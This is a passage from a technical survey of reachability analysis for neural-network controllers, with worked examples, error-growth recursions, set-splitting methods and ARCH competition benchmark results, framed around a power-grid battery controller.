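Polynomial zonotopes also take more work. Squaring one creates many new terms, so tools regularly merge the less important terms into new, independent symbols, which discards some links. Computing exact limits is slow, so Kochdumper and colleagues use a faster method that bounds each term separately. In the example it would give [−1.5, 0.125], slightly wider than the zonotope's range. The advantage of the shape is therefore largest if the tool keeps the polynomial form for as long as possible and computes a box only when it needs one.

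Some tools use other shapes. Star sets place linear constraints on the symbols and can represent the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, but they are convex, like zonotopes. Taylor models can be curved, but they store their leftover error as a box. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of error in POLAR and Verisig 2.0 to storing it this way.

The polynomial zonotope method keeps the symbols that states and outputs share when it pairs them. For a one-wheeled vehicle with a 500-neuron controller, it finished the proof in 3 seconds, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. For an airplane model with 12 state variables, it took 7 seconds and JuliaReach took 29, while Sherlock failed. The times for the other tools come from earlier papers, so differences in hardware may explain some of the gap. The method also failed on one small benchmark that POLAR had verified in 3 seconds.

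### A two-state example

Jafarpour and colleagues compare three ways of handling the link on a system simple enough to work through by hand. The plant has two states and one input u:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

In matrix form, the plant has A = [[−2, 1], [1, −2]] and B = [0, 1]. It is stable without control, and the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ makes it settle faster. Because the controller is linear, any looseness in the bound comes from the treatment of the loop, not from bounding a neural network.

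The task is to find an invariant box, which bounds the loop for all time because no path that starts inside it ever leaves. The box has half-widths w₁ and w₂, so x₁ stays between −w₁ and w₁, and x₂ stays between −w₂ and w₂. A path can leave only through one of the four sides, so it is enough to check that the motion on each side never points outward.

On the side x₁ = w₁, the rate of change of x₁ is −2w₁ + x₂. This is at most −2w₁ + w₂, so the side is safe if w₁/w₂ is at least 1/2. The controller doesn't act on x₁ directly, so this condition is the same for all three methods. They differ on the side x₂ = w₂:

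- **Input-output:** Over the whole box, u can be anywhere from −3w₁ − 3w₂ to 3w₁ + 3w₂. The largest possible rate is w₁ − 2w₂ + 3w₁ + 3w₂ = 4w₁ + w₂, which is always positive. The method therefore certifies no box of any shape.
- **Interconnection:** This method bounds u again on each side. On this side x₂ = w₂, so u is at most 3w₁ − 3w₂, and the largest rate is 4w₁ − 5w₂. The side is safe if w₁/w₂ is at most 5/4.
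- **Interaction:** This method inserts the controller's formula before bounding anything. The rate is x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₁ − 3x₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂, which is at most 2w₁ − 5w₂. The side is safe if w₁/w₂ is at most 5/2.

The conditions on the two opposite sides are the same by symmetry. The interconnection method thus certifies boxes with w₁/w₂ between 1/2 and 5/4, and the interaction method certifies those with a ratio between 1/2 and 5/2.

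The input-output method fails because at points such as (0, w₂) it allows u = 3w₂, which pushes the state out of the box. The real controller outputs −3w₂ there and pushes the state back in. The interconnection method makes a smaller error of the same kind. Its worst case sets x₁ to w₁ in the plant and to −w₁ in the controller at the same time.

Without a controller, the same calculation certifies ratios from 1/2 to 2. So the interconnection method certifies fewer boxes with the controller than without it, even though the controller helps. Only the interaction method shows that the controller enlarges the range of invariant boxes. The input-output method's shortfall depends on the strength of the controller. If both 3s in the controller's formula were 0.5, that method would certify ratios from 1/2 to 1.

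### One trajectory that bounds all the others

The same reasoning can also give bounds that change over time. Suppose the state has n variables, and a box has lower limits aᵢ and upper limits bᵢ. Each upper limit should rise at least as fast as any state on its side of the box could push it. This gives

dbᵢ/dt = the maximum of fᵢ(z, N(z)) over all z in the box with zᵢ = bᵢ,

where N is the network and fᵢ is the rate of change of variable i. The lower limits follow the corresponding minimum. Together these equations form the embedding system, which has 2n variables. Its solution from a single starting point gives a box that contains every path of the original system. A tool cannot usually find the exact maximum with a neural network in the loop, but any sound upper bound on it will do.

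In the two-state example, the embedding system has four variables. A box centered on zero stays centered, so the half-widths describe it fully. In all three methods dw₁/dt = −2w₁ + w₂. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 1, the equations give these results after one unit of time:

| Method | dw₂/dt | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | 4w₁ + w₂ | 2.99 | 11.79 |
| Interconnection | 4w₁ − 5w₂ | 0.37 | 0.37 |
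| Interaction | 2w₁ − 5w₂ | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| True range | | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The input-output bound grows without limit while the real system settles toward zero. Even the interaction method gives a box about twice as wide as necessary, because a box cannot represent how x₁ and x₂ are related as they change.

With a neural network, the tightness of the bound also depends on how often the tool calls the verifier. An earlier conference paper, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), compares three versions. The "global" version applies one output range to every side of the box. The "hybrid" version computes one affine bound with CROWN and evaluates it separately on each side. Both need one CROWN call per time step, while the "local" version makes a separate call for each of the n state variables. For ReLU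 networks, the local box always lies inside the hybrid box, which lies inside the global one.

If the plant is linear, the interaction method is never looser than the interconnection method. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear plants, because the interaction method also needs bounds on how strongly the plant responds to each variable. Jafarpour and colleagues tested all three methods on a four-variable model of a bicycle steering around an obstacle, with a network of two 100-neuron layers. The input-output method was the fastest and least accurate. The interconnection method was more accurate and only slightly slower. The interaction method was notably slower and gave tighter boxes at first, but it lost accuracy over longer horizons as its bounds on the plant's response became looser. The interconnection and interaction boxes are both sound, so a tool can take their overlap, which was tighter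 than either box alone.

Sample-and-hold weakens the argument about the sides of the box, because when a path reaches a side, the controller's output still depends on the last reading, which may have come from elsewhere in the box. Jafarpour and colleagues say that adapting the interconnection method to this is straightforward. The interaction method needs an additional bound on the error from using an old reading.

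### Joining CROWN to Taylor models on graphics processors

DiffReach, a tool that Shen and Chou published in 2026, combines CROWN bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. According to Shen and Chou, earlier combinations such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically converted the Taylor model to intervals before bounding the network, and so lost the links the model had stored. DiffReach avoids this conversion.

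A linear Taylor model and a pair of parallel affine bounds contain the same information, since both describe an output as a linear function plus an error interval. DiffReach therefore makes CROWN use the same slope for its upper and lower limits. For the two-neuron controller, such a bound is −0.75 − 0.5x ± 0.25, the same as the zonotope in the table of set shapes. This can be looser than a bound with two separate slopes, but the plant calculation can use it directly and keep the link between the controller's output and its input.

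The network's input needs similar treatment, because CROWN takes a box but the current set is a Taylor model. If the states are c + Az + r, where z holds the symbols and r is the leftover error, DiffReach bounds the function N(c + Az + r) over the ranges of z and r. The resulting bound uses the same symbols z as the state.

DiffReach also keeps only the linear polynomial terms and, optionally, their products with time, so it stores on the order of n² numbers for n variables. It does this because the number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model grows very quickly with the number of variables, and graphics processors work best on arrays of fixed size.

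Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax, an interval-based tool by Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, on a quadcopter model with 128 random starting sets. immrax was slightly faster, but its boxes were much looser and grew to infinity in up to 95 percent of cases. DiffReach's speed also makes it practical to split the starting set. In one test, splitting it into 8 pieces cut the volume of the reachable set from 92 to 28 and raised the computing time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

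The largest test modeled six quadcopters, with 72 state variables in total, pulled toward the center of the group as if by springs. DiffReach bounded 100 time steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadcopter. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 random simulations. Simulations can only underestimate the true range, so DiffReach's ranges were on average at most 37 percent too wide.

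The calculation is also differentiable, so a training program can compute how each network weight affects the width of the reachable set. Shen and Chou used this to penalize wide sets during training. The resulting controllers and plant models had much tighter reachable sets and performed only slightly worse at their tasks. This suggests that an engineer who plans to use an envelope could train the controller to have a narrow one.

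DiffReach is designed for plants that change smoothly. The remaining difficulties Shen and Chou name are long horizons and systems that switch abruptly between different equations. A power grid switches this way whenever a line trips.

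## How does the error grow as the horizon lengthens?

Long horizons are difficult because each control period starts from the set that the tool computed for the previous one, including states the system cannot reach. Each period then adds more error. Relaxing the network makes the bound on its output too wide, enclosing the plant's motion adds an error interval, and fitting the result into a simple shape before the next period adds more unreachable states.

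Whether the total error stays small over a long horizon depends mostly on whether the tool's representation of the control loop shrinks or stretches a set from one period to the next.

### The width of an interval

In a made-up example, x is the deviation of the grid frequency from its target, in some convenient unit. Without control, a tenth of the deviation disappears in each control period. The battery adds a correction u, so that

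x⁺ = 0.9x + u, with u = −0.5x,

where x⁺ is the deviation one period later. Substituting the controller's formula gives x⁺ = 0.4x. If x starts in an interval of width 1, each period multiplies the width by 0.4.

With a box bound, the tool has only an interval for u, half as wide as the interval for x. It must allow any u in that interval with any x, so each step multiplies the width of the x interval by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The affine bound u = −0.5x ± 0.03 preserves the dependence of u on x. The new width is then 0.4 times the old width plus 0.06, so it converges to 0.1 over repeated steps.

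| Periods | True width | Box bound | Affine bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 5.4 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 29 | 0.100 |

The box bound on u was exact in every period, so all of the growth in error comes from discarding the link. *ReachNN* (2019) pointed out this weakness in early tools that passed intervals from the network to the plant.

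For a general version, let the plant be x⁺ = ax + bu, known to within ±d, and let the bound on the controller be u = Kx + c ± e. The width w then follows

w⁺ = ρw + 2|b|e + 2d, with ρ = |a + bK|.

After k periods the width is

w(k) = ρᵏw(0) + (2|b|e + 2d)(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is less than 1, the effect of the initial width dies away and w approaches (2|b|e + 2d)/(1 − ρ). If ρ equals 1, the same amount of error comes in every period and the width grows in a straight line. If ρ is greater than 1, the width grows exponentially, however small e and d are. A box bound on the same controller replaces ρ with |a| + |bK|, so it can turn a loop that settles into one that appears to diverge. (With several coupled components, a matrix takes the place of ρ.)

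*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) measured how the error grew over a five-step horizon on a double integrator, a simple plant whose state is the position and velocity of an object that the controller pushes. The controller had two layers of five neurons. The error was the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

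| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Box bound from CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Box bound refined by splitting and simulation | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Affine bound | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Affine bound, initial set split into 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming | 42.6 | 207 |
| Semidefinite programming, initial set split into 16 | 670 | 12 |

Semidefinite programming is a slower optimization method that captures more of the relations between neurons. Refining the box bound cut the error by a factor of nine, while switching to an affine bound cut it by a factor of 400 and took slightly less time than the plain box bound.

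These ratios make the error look worse than it is, because a good controller shrinks the true set toward a point, which makes the denominator tiny. In the scalar example, the affine bound is about 950 times as wide as the true set after 10 periods, but its width is only 0.1. The absolute width is more useful to a modeler who needs to know whether a line stays under its limit.

Hardware limits can also stop the growth. If the battery can only deliver corrections between −0.5 and 0.5, the box-bound width after 10 periods is 6.5 instead of 29. It never exceeds 10, because a width of 10 in one period gives 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 in the next. The width stays bounded only because the plant settles by itself. With a plant factor of 1 instead of 0.9, it would grow by 1 every period once the limits applied. Everett and colleagues build such limits into the network by adding ReLUs at the end that clip its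 output to the allowed range. These ReLUs need a lower line of slope 0, since other slopes could let the bound go past the limits.

The recursion treats e as a constant, but a relaxation usually gets looser as the set widens. If the two lines around an unstable ReLU are parallel, the gap between them is at most a quarter of the width of its input range. Suppose the gaps in a network together add 0.7w to the width of its output bound. Then w⁺ = 0.4w + 0.7w = 1.1w, and the computed set grows forever although the true set shrinks. Large networks have more gaps, which is probably part of why the computed set grew without limit for the 756-neuron network that Nath and colleagues tested.

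### The wrapping effect

An interval can always fit a one-dimensional set exactly, so the scalar example has no error from the choice of shape. In two dimensions, this error can appear. Suppose a set of states starts as a square, and the plant rotates it by 45 degrees each period without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the tool starts the next period from that box, the width grows by another factor of √2. After eight periods the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

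The wrapping effect is the growth of error from enclosing each step's set in a simple shape, such as a box, before computing the next. Smaller steps make it worse. If the set rotates 10 degrees per step, each step widens the box by a factor of cos 10° + sin 10°, or about 1.16. A full turn takes 36 steps, so the final box is about 200 times too wide. A tool that shortens its steps to enclose the plant's motion more accurately can therefore end up with a looser result.

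Rotation of this kind should be common in grid models. When a generator swings against the rest of the grid, its angle and speed oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, so in suitable units the state moves around a circle. Damping shrinks the set as it rotates, but with 10-degree steps it would have to shrink the set by about 14 percent per step to cancel the growth from wrapping.

A shape that turns with the set would have no such error. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) get closer to this by choosing new directions for the faces of the enclosing shape at every step. They derive the directions from the network's weights and the form of its nonlinear functions, then use branch-and-bound to place each face. Everett and colleagues found that adding faces in fixed directions also made the sets smaller,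 but computing time rose in proportion to the number of faces.

### Computing several steps at once

Another remedy is to enclose the set less often. *OVERT* (2021) distinguishes two ways of computing a reachable set. The concrete approach computes an explicit set after every step, such as a range for each variable, and starts the next step from it. The symbolic approach combines the equations for several steps into one problem and computes an explicit set only at the end. For the rotating square, the equations for all 36 steps combine into one full turn, so the symbolic result is exact. Computing an explicit box every third step gives a final box about 42 times too wide, compared with 200 times when computing one at every step.

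Each step adds about the same number of constraints to the symbolic problem and, in a mixed-integer program, another copy of the network's yes-or-no variables. If 20 neurons are unstable in each step, a 10-step problem has 200 such variables, and in the worst case the solver may have to try 2²⁰⁰ combinations. OVERT therefore combines the two approaches. It might compute nine concrete sets, then a symbolic set for step 10 that starts from the original region, and then repeat the process from that set.

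This scheme still requires the concrete sets. To bound the plant's nonlinear functions at step 7, OVERT needs a region that contains every possible state at that step, and the quick one-step calculation supplies it. If that region is much too large, the bounds on the plant will be loose too, and some of the error will carry into the symbolic calculation.

OVERT can also skip the explicit set and use the solver to check whether any path leads to an unsafe state. This avoids the error from enclosing the final set and can prove more properties. This check would be enough to show that a battery never pushes a line past a known limit, but it doesn't produce a range that a larger model could use, so it is less helpful for building an envelope.

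Some methods keep an exact set with binary variables inside it. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for controllers with internal memory. The set's complexity grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs, so the method lets the user set a limit and meets it by replacing some exact ReLUs with the triangle relaxation. More efficient encodings also help. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) bounds the plant's equations with pieces that suit a mixed-integer solver, and reports better performance than OVERT and CORA on its benchmarks.

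One-shot reachability is the extreme case, in which a single symbolic problem covers the whole horizon. Nath and colleagues applied it to 100 steps by passing the entire chain of controller and plant calculations to a CROWN-based tool. The tool relaxes the ReLUs instead of encoding them exactly, so the computation doesn't double with every neuron. The controllers for their quadcopter models still had only two layers of eight neurons. With the initial set split into four pieces, the analysis took about two minutes on average for a two-dimensional quadcopter with six state variables, and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one with 12.

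Backward reachability can also shorten the forward calculation. It starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute sets in both directions and check whether they meet. For a vehicle model with 50 steps, they compute 47 steps forward and three backward, and divide the forward part into four hybrid runs. If no forward set touches the unsafe states, and the set at step 47 contains no state that could reach them within three steps, the vehicle is safe for the whole horizon. They use few backward steps because each generally takes more computation than a forward one. Backward sets accumulate error in the same way, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) also alternates between concrete and symbolic steps to limit it.

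### Splitting the initial set

A tool can divide the initial set into pieces, propagate each piece over the whole horizon, and take the union of the results. Each result is a sound bound for the paths that start in its piece, so the union is a sound bound for all paths from the initial set.

How much splitting helps depends on the kind of error. In the scalar example with a box bound, each piece still widens by a factor of 1.4 per period. Reducing the width after 10 periods from 29 to 0.1 would take about 290 pieces. Halving the width of each piece extends the horizon by only about two periods for the same final width, because 1.4² is roughly 2. With n state variables, the tool has to halve every side of each piece, which multiplies the work by 2ⁿ.

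Splitting the set helps far more when the error grows faster than the set does. The error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve grows roughly with the square of the width it covers. If the width follows w⁺ = 0.4w + 0.5w², for example, a set that starts with a width of 1.3 grows at every step and eventually diverges. Cutting it in half gives two pieces of width 0.65, which both shrink toward zero. A width of 1.2 stays constant, while smaller widths shrink and larger ones grow. In a case like this, a single cut turns a useless bound into a good one, and more cuts add little.

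The gain from splitting is therefore hard to predict without knowing where and when the set is growing.

### Partitioning guided by contraction

A system is contracting if any two of its paths move closer together over time. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, apply this idea to the embedding system, whose single path gives the upper and lower limits of the box. They prove a continuous-time version of the width recursion:

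error(t) ≤ eᶜᵗ · error(0) + (ℓE + mD)(eᶜᵗ − 1)/c.

Here E is the largest gap between the network's bounds and its actual output at any one state, D is the uncertainty in outside disturbances, and ℓ and m measure how strongly the plant responds to the network's output and to the disturbances, respectively. The rate c corresponds to ρ. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width fades and the total error stays bounded. The theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously, so it doesn't strictly cover sample-and-hold control.

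For the two-state plant with the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂, the rate c is 5 with the input-output method and −1 with the interconnection and interaction methods. The input-output box therefore grew while the other two shrank, although all three enclosed the same loop. For a neural network, c is hard to compute, but Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple upper estimate, which is the plant's own rate plus the product of the plant's response to the controller and the network's steepest slope. This estimate treats all feedback as if it pushed paths apart, just as the sum 0.9 + 0.5 did, so it may be positive even for a loop that contracts.

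Their algorithm instead measures the growth as it runs. In each control period, it carries a piece of the set forward for a fraction of the period (a tenth in the vehicle test) and predicts how wide the piece will be at the end. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and halves the piece along every axis. It therefore splits pieces only where and when the set is widening. The new pieces can reuse the larger piece's network bound, which saves time because bounding the network is usually the slowest step.

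On a double integrator over five steps, the algorithm produced a set with an area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, while the best uniform split took 1.47 seconds and gave 0.0090. The benefit was smaller for a four-variable vehicle with a network of two 100-neuron layers, where the algorithm gave a volume of 0.787 after 3.3 seconds and uniform splitting gave 0.803 after 4.3 seconds. Both tests covered only five control periods, and each cut of the vehicle's set produced 16 pieces, so the results don't show how the method would perform over a long horizon or with many more variables.

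### An invariant set

All of these methods cover only the times up to the end of the horizon. An invariant set, such as the invariant boxes for the two-state plant, also covers all later times.

In the scalar example, if x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the affine bound shows that it lies between −0.23 and 0.23 one period later. Because that range is inside the original interval, the same calculation applies to every later period, so a single step proves that x stays between −0.5 and 0.5 forever. Any interval centered on zero is invariant in this way if its width is at least 0.1 and the affine bound holds throughout it. With the box bound, every interval becomes 1.4 times as wide each period, so none is invariant unless the battery's output limits take effect. If those limits hold corrections to ±0.5, an interval of width 10 or more is invariant.

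A reachability tool can find an invariant set without searching for one. If the whole set computed at some step falls inside the set from an earlier step, the sets in between also cover all later times. For sample-and-hold control, these sets must include the states between readings.

Other methods try to prove long-run behavior directly. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls along every path. A barrier function separates the starting states from the unsafe ones with a boundary that no path can cross. The FABRIC paper by Akinwande and colleagues notes that such certificates are often hard to compute in practice. An invariant set also has to contain every state the system might reach at any time, so it can't show that the frequency deviation has shrunk to 0.1 by the tenth period. It is valid for only one plant, so if a line trips and the equations change, the modeler needs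 a new set.

### A comparison with a grid-based method

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a fixed grid of points over the state space, so it doesn't have to carry a set from step to step and re-enclose it each time. For each point, it calculates the smallest distance to an obstacle that could occur along a path from that point under worst-case errors. A value of zero or less means that a collision is possible. The calculation works backward in time, updating each point's value from those of its neighbors.

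*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares a method of this kind, RoVer-CoRe, with the set-based tool NNV on a simulated rover. The rover drives at 1 meter per second toward a goal behind a round obstacle, steered by a network with two layers of 128 neurons. The rover's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and the network's readings can be wrong by up to half a meter in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading.

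Both methods computed the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time. For NNV, Lin and colleagues cut the obstacle into 100 slices by heading and ran the motion backward from it. Following NNV's documented procedure, they put a box around the set after each step.

| Time (seconds) | Volume from NNV | Volume from RoVer-CoRe | NNV volume divided by RoVer-CoRe volume |
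|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 162 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 261 | 83 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 365 | 115 | 3.2 |

NNV's sets were thus 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. Because these are volumes in three dimensions, the largest ratio corresponds to sets about 47 percent wider in each direction. The true gap may be bigger because RoVer-CoRe also overestimates the danger by using box bounds for the network from α,β-CROWN. Those bounds add less error on a grid because the tool computes a separate one for each point.

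Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, but their further test suggests that wrapping by the boxes explains only part of it. When they let NNV carry each part of the set forward without boxing it, the ratio at 1 second fell from 2.38 to 2.04, a drop of about a quarter in the excess volume. The rest must come from other approximations, such as the bounds on the network and the enclosure of the plant's motion. Running NNV without boxing became impractical beyond about 1 second because the number of parts grew exponentially.

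RoVer-CoRe was also faster here, taking about 27 seconds on one graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. That advantage depends on the small number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion. If the time rose in proportion to the number of points, the six-variable problem would take about ten months on the same hardware. A model of a power grid with ten generators has about 20 state variables even if it includes only an angle and a speed for each generator, so it would need 10⁴⁰ points. The battery controller alone has two state variables, the charge and the frequency, and would need only 10,000 points.

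## What can current tools prove, and where do they fail?

Error grows with the horizon, which limits what a tool can prove about a controller. The best public record of those limits is the yearly ARCH competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe. The 2026 round had 12 benchmarks and four tools, all run on the same 64-core server.

Each benchmark consists of a plant, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement, such as avoiding an obstacle for six seconds. The result "verified" means the computed set meets the requirement, so every run from the starting set does too. "Falsified" means the tool found a run that breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means the tool could neither prove the requirement nor find a run that breaks it, usually because the computed set was too wide.

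### The tools and their results

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, encloses the network's output in polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines CROWN's bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and splits the starting set when the result is too loose. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. immrax, from Georgia Tech, computes a single trajectory of an embedding system. It treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the verdict, and it returned results for only six problems.

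The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. No controller has more than 12 inputs or six outputs.

Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so CORA's results cover 23 problems. Together, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement in 14 of these, found violations in seven and left two unresolved, though each tool alone settled fewer. The table gives the time in seconds that each tool took to complete a proof on some of the problems.

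| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (seconds) | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 6 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
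| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 | 500 | 227, from a smaller starting set | unknown | no result |

Violations were much easier to establish, because a single run that breaks the requirement is enough. In the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables, the controller violates its requirement within seven control periods if every uncertain variable starts at its highest value. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in under seven seconds.

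The developers tuned their tools for each benchmark, and the times in the table do not include that work. JuliaReach, for example, used different error tolerances and divided the starting set differently from one problem to the next. A modeler with a new controller would probably have to do similar tuning.

### The quadrotor and the double pendulum

The quadrotor benchmark tests whether a small four-rotor aircraft reaches a narrow band of altitudes and stays there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's result was inconclusive, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It completed a proof only after its developers shrank each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its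 width, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

Only CORA failed on the double pendulum. CROWN-Reach proved the requirement in 67 seconds with 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes with 72. Neither the number of state variables nor a tool's record on other problems predicts very well whether the tool will succeed, so it makes sense to try more than one before concluding that a controller is too hard to verify.

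### Spacecraft docking

The docking benchmark looks easier than the quadrotor. The plant is linear and has only four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The network has two layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

In simulation the runs look stable, but CORA's computed set explodes over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach could not complete a proof either.

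Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved the same requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The exploding reachable set is also a problem whatever form the requirement takes.

A small margin at the start may also contribute. The starting set includes states 99 meters from the target with a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2 percent in the first step would be enough to prevent a proof. Halving the starting velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, which leaves much more room for error.

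### CartPole

In CartPole, a network balances a pole by moving the cart underneath it. The plant has four state variables and the horizon is only 10 seconds, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to analyze 500 control steps. No other benchmark has more than 50.

The requirement is also strict. The cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second onward. A control loop can achieve this hundredfold reduction over the first 400 steps by shrinking deviations just over 1 percent per step, but such a low rate does little to cancel the error that the tool adds at each step.

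CORA completed a proof only after its developers cut every starting range to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the full set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the computed sets looser.

GoTube, a statistical tool, did better here. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that it verified the full CartPole problem in 40 seconds. Its results hold with 90 percent confidence, so they are not sound bounds, but they might still be useful to a modeler who can accept a small chance that the set misses a reachable state.

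### Training a controller to be verifiable

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers on the same task. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region around (0, 0) after six seconds. Both controllers are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other learned from whole sets of states.

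CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the controller trained on sets. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax completed proofs only for the set-trained controller. These results come from one pair of controllers, so the factor of 180 between CORA's times may not carry over to other tasks, but the advantage appeared with several verification methods.

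Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the training method:

1. Take a state from a simulated run and surround it with every reading that the controller might receive if its sensors were wrong by up to a fixed amount.
2. Enclose the network's outputs over all those readings in a zonotope.
3. Adjust the weights to increase the expected reward, as in ordinary training, and also to make the zonotope narrower.

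The resulting controllers passed verification with errors in the readings up to nine times larger than other controllers could tolerate. Some of those other controllers had undergone adversarial training, which searches for individual readings that make the controller perform badly and trains on those. They coped well with the kind of attack they had trained on, but reachability analysis could guarantee no better performance for them than for controllers with ordinary training.

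Training on sets can make the controller less sensitive, which narrows its true range of outputs. It can also find weights that are easier to bound, even if the controller's behavior stays the same.

The two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) illustrates the second effect. For x between −1 and 1, interval propagation computes a range three times as wide as the true range, because it treats the two neurons as independent even though both depend on x. The network M(x) = ReLU(−x) − 1 gives the same output as N for every x in that region, but it has only one neuron, so interval propagation computes its exact range, [−1, 0]. Training that penalizes the computed width favors weights like those of M.

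Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, found this effect in a simple vehicle model. In every training iteration, they used CROWN to compute reachable sets over the whole horizon and adjusted the weights to improve those sets. They trained one controller with a heavy penalty on the sets' volume and another with a light one. Sampled runs of the two were almost identical, but the computed sets were much tighter with the heavy penalty.

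A linear controller trained for a task with two obstacles avoided both in sampled runs, but its computed reachable sets overlapped one of them. The sets computed for a neural controller with three hidden layers overlapped neither, so a simpler controller is not always easier to verify.

Another of their penalties encourages the sets to stop moving near the goal. In one test, the set at step 23 fell inside the set at step 22, so the earlier set was invariant. But that set was about 5.5 units long, and the goal region was only one unit across.

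### What to penalize

Wendl and colleagues penalize the width of the controller's output, while Chaudhury and colleagues penalize the volume of the states the control loop can reach. The choice matters for a controller meant to respond to disturbances, because reducing one quantity can increase the other.

In the frequency example, the deviation follows x⁺ = 0.9x + u and the battery uses u = −0.5x. A penalty on the width of u alone would favor u = 0, a battery that does nothing. A penalty on the width of x⁺ would favor u = −0.9x, which removes the whole deviation in one period. The reward in Wendl and colleagues' method discourages inaction, but some bias toward it remains. One of their quadrotor controllers reached its goal more slowly than the one from ordinary training.

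A narrow range of battery outputs is convenient for a cascade model because it leads directly to a narrow range of line flows. But an engineer who trains the controller for that alone could produce a battery that is easy to model and does little to help the grid. Penalizing the quantity that has to be bounded in the larger model, such as the flow on a line close to its limit, would be safer. No published study appears to have tried this with a cascade model.

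Training on sets also takes longer. On the navigation task, the faster version of Wendl and colleagues' method took nearly twice as long as ordinary training. The other version, which also passes sets through the network that estimates future reward, took about five times as long. Neither version guarantees a safe controller, so the controller still has to be verified after training.

Long horizons are also still difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon to five times its original length in quadcopter tests, the median volume of the computed sets rose from 1.9 to 18.6 times the volume found by sampling. That figure excludes the runs whose computed sets became infinite, which were 42 percent of the total, or 24 percent when they split the starting set into eight pieces.

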